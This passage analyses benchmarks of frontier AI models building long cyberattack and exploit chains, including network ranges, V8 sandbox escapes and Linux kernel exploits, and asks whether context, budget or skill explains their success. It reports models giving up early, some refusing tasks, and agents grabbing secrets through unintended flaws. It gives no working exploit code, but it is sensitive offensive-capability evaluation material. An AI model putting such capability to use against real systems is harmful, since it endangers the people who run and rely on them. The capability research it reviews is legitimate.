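Later work found the same difference between model generations. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and that of the best models available from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that would take a human longer also needed more tokens, even when AISI counted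 only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Some of the extra budget therefore goes to work that the task requires, and not only to repeated mistakes.

On the 32-step range, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had set a limit of 10 million, it would have concluded that none of the models it tested could complete the attack. A larger budget can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model.

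However, token budget can't explain the differences between models. With 100 million tokens each, the first Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The models that got further have some ability that lets them make more progress with the same number of tokens.

More tokens don't help every model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined five models on the range, including the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. They counted a model as having levelled off if, by the end, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low number of steps and Mythos Preview at a high one. The newer checkpoint's unfinished runs therefore probably needed something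 other than a moderately larger token budget.

### What the token budget counts

What these results show about context depends on how AISI counted tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI or with it, state that the budgets cover input, output and reasoning tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens therefore consists largely of history that the model processes again at every turn. AISI also reports that a full range run with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, or about 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charges several times that for new input to these models, so most of the tokens were probably read from a cache at a lower price.

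The range runs almost certainly used compaction too. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the working context exceeded 130,000 tokens. Their range results come from earlier AISI tests, whose procedure they describe as "near-identical". Arithmetic also supports this for models with a 200,000-token context window. If every turn adds *g* tokens to the history, the agent has processed about 200,000² / (2*g*) tokens when the window fills. To reach 100 million tokens without shortening its history, it could add only 200 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that reads the output of its commands.

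It is possible to estimate how often the agent lost its original history. Suppose that compaction starts at *c* tokens and leaves a summary of *b* tokens. The number of tokens processed between one compaction and the next is then:

tokens between compactions ≈ (*c*² − *b*²) / 2*g*

With *c* at 130,000, *b* at 10,000 and *g* at 2,000 new tokens per turn, this comes to 4.2 million tokens. An agent would compact its history 23 times in a run of 100 million tokens. With *g* at 400, it would do so 4 times, first at about 21 million tokens. The values of *b* and *g* are invented, but with either value of *g*, an agent would have compacted its history at least once before 30 million tokens, the smallest budget that produced a finished run.

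If the range runs used the 130,000-token limit, the simplest version of the context explanation is wrong for these results. An agent that finished the range worked from summaries, saved files, or information it had looked up again, rather than having everything it had found in its context. A model with a million-token window gained nothing from the extra room, because the scaffold shortened its history long before the window was full.

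### Two readings of the same results

AISI's explanation of why older models stopped improving gives some support to the idea that larger effective context matters. It cites poor state tracking, which is mainly a failure to use earlier information, but also poor recovery and planning, which are not. AISI did not measure how much each weakness contributed. Its curves show when a model stopped making progress but not why, so the explanation is AISI's interpretation.

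The strict form of the context explanation could also hold when the window is fixed. With the same 130,000 tokens of history, one model may find a password that another misses, or write a summary that keeps it. Either would help the model get further on the same budget.

Opus 4.6 gets further with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million, even though its effective context is the same. Such gains within a single model support the budget explanation, but the model needs compaction to use the larger budget.

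AISI says it "cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability". It does think that the ability to use a larger budget depends on the model, because newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did with the same type of scaffold. That is a reasonable inference, but a scaffold can suit one model better than another. A model trained to use compaction, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was, might make better use of AISI's compaction tool for that reason alone.

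Results on shorter tasks suggest that much of the improvement has little to do with long histories. AISI's narrow collection includes six tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. If that limit also counts re-read text and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a run would end after about 50 turns with 100,000 tokens of history. A larger window would make no difference because there would be nothing to compact. These tasks are self-contained, so the results are better evidence of skill than of the ability to carry out long chains, but they do show that a model can complete a full day of human work without an enormous history.

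McFadyen and colleagues broke down the improvement on 71 narrow cyber tasks, leaving out the 32-step range because it is a single task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach, especially difficult ones, and solved those tasks more consistently and with fewer output tokens. If newer models were merely more persistent, they would probably use more tokens. Greater skill or fewer mistakes per step would explain the pattern more naturally, though better use of context could contribute to both.

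AISI's procedure also makes persistence less important. In the main experiments, when a model submitted a wrong solution, the scaffold prompted it to refine that solution or try another approach. The cyber tests used a very similar procedure, in which the model learned whether it had completed the task but not how far it had got. A model that would normally declare success too early therefore had a reason to continue. Models may differ more in their willingness to keep working in ordinary use than they did in these tests.

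Dividing the same budget among several fresh starts also tests whether a long history matters. McFadyen and colleagues did this outside security, on Terminal-Bench. One run with 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time on average. When they split the budget into ten separate runs and counted a success if any of them solved the task, the rate rose to 72.0%. An agent that starts again loses everything it has learned, so in most cases the long history apparently helped less than nine extra attempts did. However, newer models benefited less from fresh starts, and Opus 4.6 did worse with them than with one long run. Newer models seem to get more out of a continuous run, as expected if larger effective context is the reason, but better recovery and planning would have the same effect. On the range, fresh starts of 10 million tokens would be useless, since no model has finished with fewer than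 30 million.

### Where agents stopped in AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) describes a second set of ranges that gives some detail about what an agent was missing when it stopped, which success rates and step counts don't show. The ranges are eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which only 43 belong to the intended attack paths. The rest are decoys or supporting services, so an agent must work out where to spend its effort. Some networks also contain antivirus software, traps for intruders or a simulated defender, all of which AISI's range lacks.

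Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, three times each, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per run. They scored each agent by the share of targets it took over, with mostly one target per machine. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex did best, at 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code reached 15.0%, and the other four combinations scored 5.7% to 13.0%. These percentages are not comparable with AISI's finishing rates, because an agent here gets credit for every target it takes over. The top two combinations also differ in both model and scaffold, so their scores don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

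The two-hour limit constrained some agents. GLM-5.1's runs lasted 111 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5's lasted 85. A model served more slowly could therefore score lower regardless of its ability.

Liu and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. First, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, where an experienced attacker would have moved on. Second, they were poor at gathering information and using it to continue the attack. In one representative case, agents had to take over the company's internal wiki, find credentials in it, and use them to open the company's code repository, where the code would reveal a weakness in a third system. Agents took over the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the credentials and could not continue the chain.

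In the wiki case, the agent never had the credentials in its context, so a larger effective context would not have helped. This differs from the garden-centre attack, where the agent found a password at step 3 and had to remember it until step 20. The agent in the wiki case lacked the habit of searching a newly captured machine for anything that might be useful later. Liu and colleagues chose this case as representative but don't report how many failures were of the same kind, so we can't conclude from it that forgetting is rare.

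Their experiment with hints gives broader evidence. At the first level of help, the agent received a map of the network showing which parts it could reach. At the second, it also received specific weaknesses and other clues, sometimes including where to find leaked credentials. If agents often failed because they lost track of the network's layout, the map should have helped, because it was in the task instructions from the start. With the map, GPT-5.5 barely changed, going from 31.7% to 32.5%, and Opus 4.7 fell from 15.0% to 10.6%. With the second level of help, they rose to 46.3% and 30.1%.

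Agents therefore gained most from information they would otherwise have had to discover. This is evidence against poor tracking of the network's layout as the main obstacle, but agents may still have forgotten other things, because the map contained no passwords and the hints did not remind them of what they had already found. Even with detailed hints, GPT-5.5 failed to take over more than half of the targets. Knowing about a weakness was often not enough to exploit it or use it to reach the next machine.

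Repeated runs of the same agent also differed considerably. In one network, GPT-5.5 failed to take over a vulnerable service with a standard attack tool in one run, but succeeded in another by writing its own exploit. The model, scaffold and context window were the same both times, so the difference came from the approach it happened to choose. GPT-5.5 took over 43.9% of the targets in at least one of its three attempts, compared with an average of 31.7% per attempt, so some of its failures were at steps it could perform.

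A more specialised scaffold did not solve the problem in the cases Liu and colleagues examined. They gave the wiki task and similar failures to PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for authorised attacks on computer systems, with the same tools and budget. It surveyed the network and tested for weaknesses, but it too failed to search for credentials that would lead further in. Every other agent had already failed these cases, so the test provides little evidence about how much a specialised scaffold might help on easier ones.

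## ExploitBench and the stage at which models stop

Network ranges record how many machines an agent captures, but not the many smaller steps that capturing one machine can take. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) looked at those steps by testing the other form of exploit chain, in which everything happens inside one program, and recording the stage each model reached.

The target program is V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Lee and Brumley collected 41 flaws in V8 that its developers had already fixed. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code from before the fix, the fix itself, several working builds and standard debugging tools. The agent only has to exploit the flaw, not find it. V8's normal defences stay on. The most important here is the V8 sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a page's objects, so a flaw there doesn't expose the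 rest of the program.

Agents had 300 turns per run and three runs per flaw. An agent can submit exploit code as often as it likes, and grading software reports which of 16 capabilities the code demonstrated. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the software stores a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test three times with memory arranged differently and gives credit only if the exploit passes every time. The agent keeps that credit for the rest of the run.

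The capabilities fall into five tiers, from lowest to highest:

- **Coverage.** The agent's code makes V8 run the flawed lines.
- **Triggering.** The flawed version misbehaves where the fixed version does not, usually by crashing.
- **Engine primitives.** The agent can forge objects or read and write memory, but only inside the sandbox.
- **General primitives.** The agent can read or write memory outside the sandbox, or learn where parts of the program are in memory.
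- **Control.** The agent redirects the program and finally runs code of its own choosing, which is called arbitrary code execution.

In an article for the security company Bugcrowd, Brumley explains what the tiers mean to defenders. A crash normally leads to a low-priority request for a fix, while a flaw that gives full control needs a patch immediately. He estimates that a person needs years of specialised training to turn a crash into full control.

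In the plain version of this experiment, a pass-or-fail test would have given eight of the nine models a score of zero. The ladder separates a model that can't crash the program from one that builds several primitives and then gets stuck, which helps distinguish the proposed causes. Occasional slips would spread failures along the chain, a missing skill would concentrate them at one stage, and forgetting would make failures more common as the history grows.

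### The sandbox as the main obstacle

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of its three runs. All nine models made V8 run the flawed code for at least 38 of the flaws.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Engine primitives | General primitives | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
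| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker public models mostly stopped before they had built any exploit primitive. The stronger ones built primitives inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it. GPT-5.5 came closest to full control. It used one flaw to redirect the program's execution but could not run its own code.

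Mythos Preview also often failed to get past the sandbox. Lee and Brumley put its probability of moving from engine primitives to general ones at about 1, but they calculate this only for the 21 flaws on which it succeeded. It had engine primitives on 35 flaws but never got past the sandbox on 14 of them. It built general primitives in 41 of the 99 runs in which it had engine primitives, compared with 2 of 31 for GPT-5.5 and none of 45 for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 combined.

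Mythos Preview built its first engine primitive at turn 139 on average, GPT-5.5 at turn 155 and Opus 4.7 at turn 161. Mythos Preview built its first general primitive at turn 206 on average. These averages cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that the history probably grows by roughly half between the two stages. If the longer history made GPT-5.5 fail between these stages in 29 of 31 runs, its use of earlier text would have to get much worse over a fairly short stretch, so a missing skill more easily explains the sharp drop.

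Accounts of who ran the tests differ. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but took no part in the measurements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and that the benchmark's creators then verified the results. The grading software makes false credit unlikely in either case, but the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on Anthropic having used the same settings.

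### Flaws in WebAssembly and in the compiler

Public models did much better on some kinds of flaw than others. V8 runs WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages, as well as JavaScript. Several public models built engine primitives from WebAssembly flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another. None built any from flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while the page is running.

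Lee and Brumley attribute this difference to the reasoning each kind requires. In the WebAssembly cases, there are few rules about data types, the relevant code is in one place, and published descriptions of V8 explain the short route from the mistake to a primitive. With a compiler flaw, the agent has to work out how several rounds of optimisation change the program, and in what order, and predict when V8 will switch from interpreting a function to compiling it.

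That is a plausible case for specialist skill, but the context explanation predicts the same pattern. An agent that reasons about several rounds of optimisation has to combine facts from different parts of the source code, and those facts may be far apart in the agent's history. When the relevant code is all in one place, the agent has less to connect. The difficulty of the reasoning and the spread of the facts vary together in the benchmark, so it can't separate their effects.

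The tests for triggering can miss compiler flaws, which often produce wrong machine code without crashing the program. This exaggerates the contrast at that stage, but it doesn't explain the absence of engine primitives, because the grading software tests for those directly.

Six of Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits came from WebAssembly flaws, three from the compiler family and nine from an older set of flaws. Lee and Brumley infer that the kind of flaw matters much less once a model can reason well enough. But they don't compare these counts with the number of flaws of each kind, so Mythos Preview may still be considerably better at exploiting one kind than another.

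In one exploit, the model carried out a plan that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had considered and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Lee and Brumley also report that agents drew on general techniques from their training data and did not simply reproduce published exploits. Because these techniques were learned during training, a larger context window would not supply them.

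### Coaching and the vendor's own tool

Lee and Brumley ran the tests in three versions, or arms. The main arm uses a plain runner, a scaffold that gives every model the same instructions and the same six tools. The runner never coaches the model or shortens its history.

The second arm adds automatic messages. If the agent goes 50 turns without submitting anything, it gets a message to submit what it has. After 75% of the turns, it gets a message to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach. If it stops early, it gets a message to continue. Lee and Brumley added these messages because some models stopped before using all their turns.

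The third arm replaces the plain runner with the vendor's own command-line tool, which has its own instructions and its own ways of managing history and organising tool calls. Lee and Brumley tested only one combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex. With 41 flaws and three runs of each, the three arms came to 2,337 runs.

| GPT-5.5 with | Triggered the flaw | Engine primitives | General primitives | Redirected the program | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per run |
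|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain runner | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
| Coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 build engine primitives on nine more flaws, which suggests that it had often stopped, or failed to submit its work, before reaching its limit. But coaching did not help it escape the sandbox more often. Persistence therefore seems to matter in the middle stages and much less at the stage where public models usually fail.

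Coaching affected other models differently. Kimi K2.6 went from gaining engine primitives on no flaws to gaining them on three, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8. Gemini's coached runs had about three times as many failures in its online service, which ended runs early, so the drop may be weak evidence of how it handles coaching.

Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it. Cheng and colleagues give a combined total of 21, so it succeeded on 13 flaws in both arms, five only without coaching and three only with it. Its average score also barely changed, from 9.55 capabilities out of 16 without coaching to 9.90 with it, according to The Decoder. The one larger change was at the sandbox, where it built general primitives on 27 flaws with coaching and 21 without. The six extra flaws could be chance, given that eight flaws led to code execution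 in only one arm, but they are a reason not to dismiss coaching entirely.

The paper reports only one case of arbitrary code execution by a public model. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, exploited a WebAssembly flaw to run its own code at turn 165, at a cost of $17.80. With the plain runner, it had already obtained every other capability on this flaw in one of its runs, including control over where the program went next, so Codex added only the last step of the chain.

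This case is too small to show that Codex raised the model's limit. Mythos Preview gained or lost several flaws between one set of three runs and another, so a gain of one flaw could easily be luck. Cheng and colleagues describe a scoreboard on which the only other model to reach code execution did so on just two flaws, also with a vendor's scaffold. Brumley writes that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on about half the flaws, which conflicts with the paper's figure of at most 2 in any arm. Half is close to GPT-5.5's coached result *inside* the sandbox, 22 of 41, so Brumley may have confused the two stages.

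### What the runs show about context management

Lee and Brumley conclude that, for models with large context windows, a lack of coaching and context management does "not appear to be a capability barrier", although these aids can save time and money.

The claim about savings fits Codex, which cost about a fifth as much per run as the plain runner, partly because it ended runs earlier. The claim doesn't fit coaching, which raised the average cost for eight of the nine models, including from $204 to $299 per run for Mythos Preview. The exception was Gemini, whose runs often ended early because of the technical failures.

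The paper doesn't provide enough information to assess the claim about capability. We can't tell whether a larger window or better management of the history would have helped without knowing how often the history filled the window. Lee and Brumley don't report the size of each model's window, the number of runs that filled it, or whether Codex compacted its history during the successful run or any other.

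Some of their settings allow a rough estimate. The runner cuts the output of each command to 2,000 characters, or perhaps 500 tokens. If an agent runs one command per turn, then:

300 turns × 500 tokens per turn = 150,000 tokens

This excludes the model's own writing and any long files it opens. The instructions also urge the model to make several tool calls at once. At four per turn, the total would be 600,000 tokens. A million-token window would usually hold such a run, but a 200,000-token window could fill well before turn 300.

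Kang and colleagues, who later used the same runner software, report that a run ends when the model replies without calling a tool or when its history reaches the context limit. Lee and Brumley argue against a shortage of turns as the cause of failure because failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left and did not cluster at 300. But runs that filled their context windows would also end at various points before turn 300, so the observation is evidence against a turn limit but does not rule out a context limit.

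A full context window was probably not the usual reason that runs ended for models with large windows. Kang and colleagues gave two models with million-token windows up to 2,000 turns under the original stopping rule, and at least 92% of each model's runs ended because the model stopped. A full window can have ended no more than about 7% of them. Neither model was in the original study, and the result doesn't cover models with smaller windows.

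### Whether more turns would have helped

Lee and Brumley describe the obstacle as a "reasoning-shape limit rather than a budget limit". They cite the varied stopping points and also argue that each new capability takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, so extra turns would soon stop helping. Their averages don't show this tenfold growth. On average, Mythos Preview first reached the flawed code at turn 63, built an engine primitive at turn 139 and built a general primitive at turn 206. Its cheapest complete exploit of the WebAssembly flaw that GPT-5.5 also exploited took 94 turns in total.

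An agent that builds its first engine primitive at turn 240 has few turns left to escape the sandbox, so the 300-turn limit must have ended some runs that could have gone further. In later OpenAI results on a newer set of 20 V8 flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved code execution 5.5% of the time under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI calls the lower score an artifact of the turn limit.

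As with AISI's token budget, though, the 300-turn limit can't explain the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models, because it applied to all of them.

### What remains of the context explanation

The benchmark counts most clearly against the idea that long exploit chains require a model to continue across several context windows. Mythos Preview completed exploits for 18 flaws with a runner that never summarised its history, so compaction can't explain its success. Lee and Brumley report that about 99% of the input came from the cache when they connected directly to the models' providers. This is consistent with their description of the runner, since compaction would have disrupted cache reuse.

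These results limit OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but don't refute it. They show that a model can build a difficult exploit without compaction, but not whether it could get through a large network that way. OpenAI was describing challenges in which long logs fill the context window, whereas this runner cuts long output before the model sees it. An attack on a network may also last much longer than 300 turns.

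The evidence about window size is weaker. If some public models had smaller windows than Mythos Preview, a full window may have ended some of their runs, and Lee and Brumley's figures can't rule this out. But a full window probably doesn't explain all the failures at the sandbox, because GPT-5.5 had usually built its engine primitives by the middle of the run. GPT-5.5 also did no better there with Codex, which can compact a full history, than with the plain runner.

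None of the three arms tests effective context in the strict sense. The plain runner keeps earlier findings in view until the run ends, but the model may still overlook them. An agent might read at turn 30 that V8 skips a check, then fail to see at turn 170 that it needs this fact to leave the sandbox. The result would be the same if the model had remembered the fact but not known how to use it. The Codex results don't separate these cases either, because Codex changes the model's instructions and tools along with its history.

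GPT-5.6 Sol is apparently much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but not at the kind of retrieval from long texts that MRCR tests. This is some evidence against effective context as the main cause. GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview in the original ExploitBench study. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. The two OpenAI models' reported scores on long MRCR texts are almost identical.

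The comparison has two weaknesses. First, an MRCR score may be a poor measure of how well a model connects facts in source code. Second, the settings may have differed. OpenAI ran every model with "reasoning continuity" enabled, which presumably means that the model could still use its reasoning from earlier turns. Lee and Brumley do not say whether their runner allowed this. If it did not, the original GPT-5.5 runs had less useful text in their working context, and part of the improvement could come from restoring it.

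The failed runs could provide better evidence. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts for all the public models, so a researcher could check whether the agents that stopped at the sandbox had already seen the facts they needed. If they usually had but did not use those facts, poor use of context would remain a plausible explanation. If they used the facts correctly and still couldn't build the next primitive, a lack of skill would be the more likely cause.

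## Different models in the same scaffold

In the main ExploitBench comparison, every model ran in the same plain scaffold. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used commercial coding agents instead. OpenAI's models ran in Codex CLI, Google's in Gemini CLI and Anthropic's in Claude Code, so comparing models from different developers changes the scaffold as well as the model. Comparing Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, or GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, avoids most of this problem.

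ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw that developers have since fixed. 520 of the flaws are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 are in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It must turn these into an exploit that runs code it has no permission to run. It gets one attempt of up to two hours, and the usual defences are off in the main experiment.

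Each target holds a secret value that an agent can read only by running unauthorised code. After the agent submits the value, a second agent reads the record of the run and checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. Codex agreed with the experts on all 58, while Claude Code agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits that relied on other flaws. Only Claude Code judged the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so their totals may be slightly too high.

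No agent could score close to 898. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws let an agent run its own code, even with the defences off, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

### Two pairs of models

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Average model calls per task | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 289 | 102 |
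| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 286 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 54 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 246 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 375 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 444 | 104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 175 | 76 |

Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, with the same version of Claude Code, the same reasoning setting and almost the same number of calls. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many as GPT-5.4 with 15% fewer calls. Neither the scaffold nor the number of calls can explain gaps this large.

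The Claude comparison has some flaws because Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions and Anthropic helped to run both models. The two models may also have used different amounts of computation for the same number of calls. Mythos Preview took about 21 seconds per call, compared with about 14 for Opus 4.6, possibly because it reasoned for longer before each action or because its servers were slower. The GPT pair doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5.5 used fewer calls and less time per call.

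GPT-5.4 also refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. At its usual success rate, it would have solved about two of them, which would hardly narrow the gap.

Agents often obtained the secret through a flaw other than the intended one. If these cases also count as successes, the gaps shrink but remain large. Mythos Preview then leads Opus 4.6 by 226 to 36, and GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 210 to 65.

### Long-context scores beside the results

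Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview indicates that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both accept a million tokens, so the size of the context window doesn't explain the difference between them either. Effective context could still explain it, since Mythos Preview scored about twice as high on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow connections through a long text.

The runs may not have been long enough for this to matter. If each call added 2,000 tokens, 289 calls would produce 578,000 tokens of history, well within the range that the GraphWalks scores cover. At 400 tokens per call, they would produce only 116,000, less than half the length at which that range begins. Wang and colleagues don't report how much text was in the models' context or how often the scaffolds compacted it.

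Comparisons between developers are less controlled, but they suggest that effective context is not the main cause. The table lists ExploitGym results alongside scores from Anthropic's system card. USAMO is a mathematics competition whose problems each take only a few lines to state, and SWE-bench Pro tests software repair.

| Model | ExploitGym tasks solved | GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens | USAMO 2026 | SWE-bench Pro |
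|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 80.0% | 97.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 21.4% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 38.7% | 42.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | — | 74.4% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored about half as high as Opus 4.6 on GraphWalks but solved more than three times as many tasks. GPT-5.5 solved eight times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, even though CodingFleet lists almost equal scores for them on the long MRCR test. Codex may have managed the history better than Claude Code, which would weaken both comparisons. But if long-context ability were the main limit, Opus 4.6 should have done much better relative to the GPT models.

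The mathematics scores match the ExploitGym order better, apart from Gemini. Four models are too few to show a relationship, and two of the three models that graded the proofs came from Anthropic. Still, the scores show that Mythos Preview improved greatly at reasoning that requires almost no input text, which a better memory for long histories can't explain.

### Agents that stopped early

Opus 4.7's results give only weak support to the context explanation. It scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6 on the long MRCR test and solved only 7 tasks to Opus 4.6's 15, but it averaged only 54 calls per task. At 2,000 tokens per call, that is a history of 108,000 tokens, far shorter than the million-token texts on which it retrieved poorly.

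Wang and colleagues found in the run records that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped because they judged the flaw unexploitable. Some of these judgements must have been right, since perhaps a third of the flaws can't give control. But Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, while the successful runs of Opus 4.6 took 18. Opus 4.7 also solved more tasks per call, about one per 6,900 calls, compared with one per 17,100 for Opus 4.6. Its low total therefore seems to reflect giving up more than forgetting. Kang and colleagues later tested persistence more directly by telling such agents to continue.

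In a few runs, other agents also decided that the flaw they had been given was useless, but they searched the program for a new one. More often, an agent found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the first and switched to it. Mythos Preview obtained 69 secrets through unintended flaws and GPT-5.5 obtained 90. These runs earned no credit, but they show agents changing their approach, which is part of what the recovery explanation predicts.

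### Six hours instead of two

The two-hour limit cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, according to Wang and colleagues. This order is surprising because Mythos Preview's runs lasted much longer on average. The researchers then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task.

Opus 4.6 had solved about 15 tasks after half an hour and solved almost nothing after that. Mythos Preview solved tasks quickly during the first hour and was still solving new ones long after the second hour. Together, the two-hour runs solved 190 different tasks, and the six-hour runs raised that total to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved almost all of the 49 extra tasks. Some of these may be due to a second attempt rather than the extra hours, but the two models still clearly differ.

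Wang and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 lacks the "sustained reasoning capacity" that harder targets require. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment didn't test it. Opus 4.6's successes took 102 calls on average, so it succeeded while its history was short and then stopped succeeding. This could happen because it uses long histories badly, or because it can solve only the easy tasks, which tend to take fewer calls. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because task difficulty and history length increase together.

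The early part of the curve is some evidence that skill explains the difference. Mythos Preview began making rapid gains in the first hour, before its history could have grown to its full length. A model whose main advantage was memory would probably pull ahead later.

### Defences as extra steps

Wang and colleagues repeated every solved task with the standard defences on. This makes the chain longer, because an agent must get past the defences before its original plan can work.

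| Model | Solved without defences | Solved again with defences | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

The newer model in each pair kept a larger share of its solved tasks, even though these presumably included harder ones. Agents don't always succeed twice at the same task, so some of these losses would have happened without defences.

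One GPT-5.4 run shows how a defence can break a chain. The agent started with an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8. It found related misbehaviour in the normal version, used this to read memory, and then took control using memory addresses it had read earlier. The chain depended on earlier findings, which the agent used correctly. With the defences on, GPT-5.4 failed because it could no longer work out those addresses reliably and the isolation blocked its last steps, and better recall of earlier findings would not have solved either problem.

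The results also vary by type of software. In V8, where the defences include the sandbox that stopped most models in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27. In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks and kept more of its exploits, 8 of 22 compared with 3 of 12 for Mythos Preview. If one general ability, such as effective context, decided how long a chain a model could finish, the same model should lead in both. Specialist skill explains the reversal more easily, though the kernel numbers are small enough that chance may have played a part.

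### Anthropic's Firefox comparison

Anthropic reports an even larger gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It then tried several hundred times to exploit them and succeeded twice. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 cases.

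In the later version of the test, described in Anthropic's system card, the model receives crashes in 50 categories and must choose which to develop. It makes five attempts per category, or 250 in all, so Mythos Preview's success rate was probably about 72%. The target lacks the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a success would not give control of a real browser. Opus 4.6's original attempts were less formal, but it was also far behind Mythos Preview in the standardised test.

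Nearly all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever category the run started from. Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Because most successes followed a similar route, the compounding formula can be applied with a little more confidence than in ExploitGym. Suppose Opus 4.6 finished 1% of attempts, which is generous, and Mythos Preview finished 72%. If both faced the same number of equal steps, then:

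ln(*p* for Opus 4.6) / ln(*p* for Mythos Preview) = ln(0.01) / ln(0.72) ≈ 14

When errors are rare, this ratio is roughly the ratio of the two error rates, so Opus 4.6 would have made about 14 times as many errors per step, however many steps there were. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 3.4. The comparison is rough because the repairs are very different tasks, but it suggests that a general drop in careless mistakes can't explain the whole gap, and that Opus 4.6 was failing at one or two particular steps.

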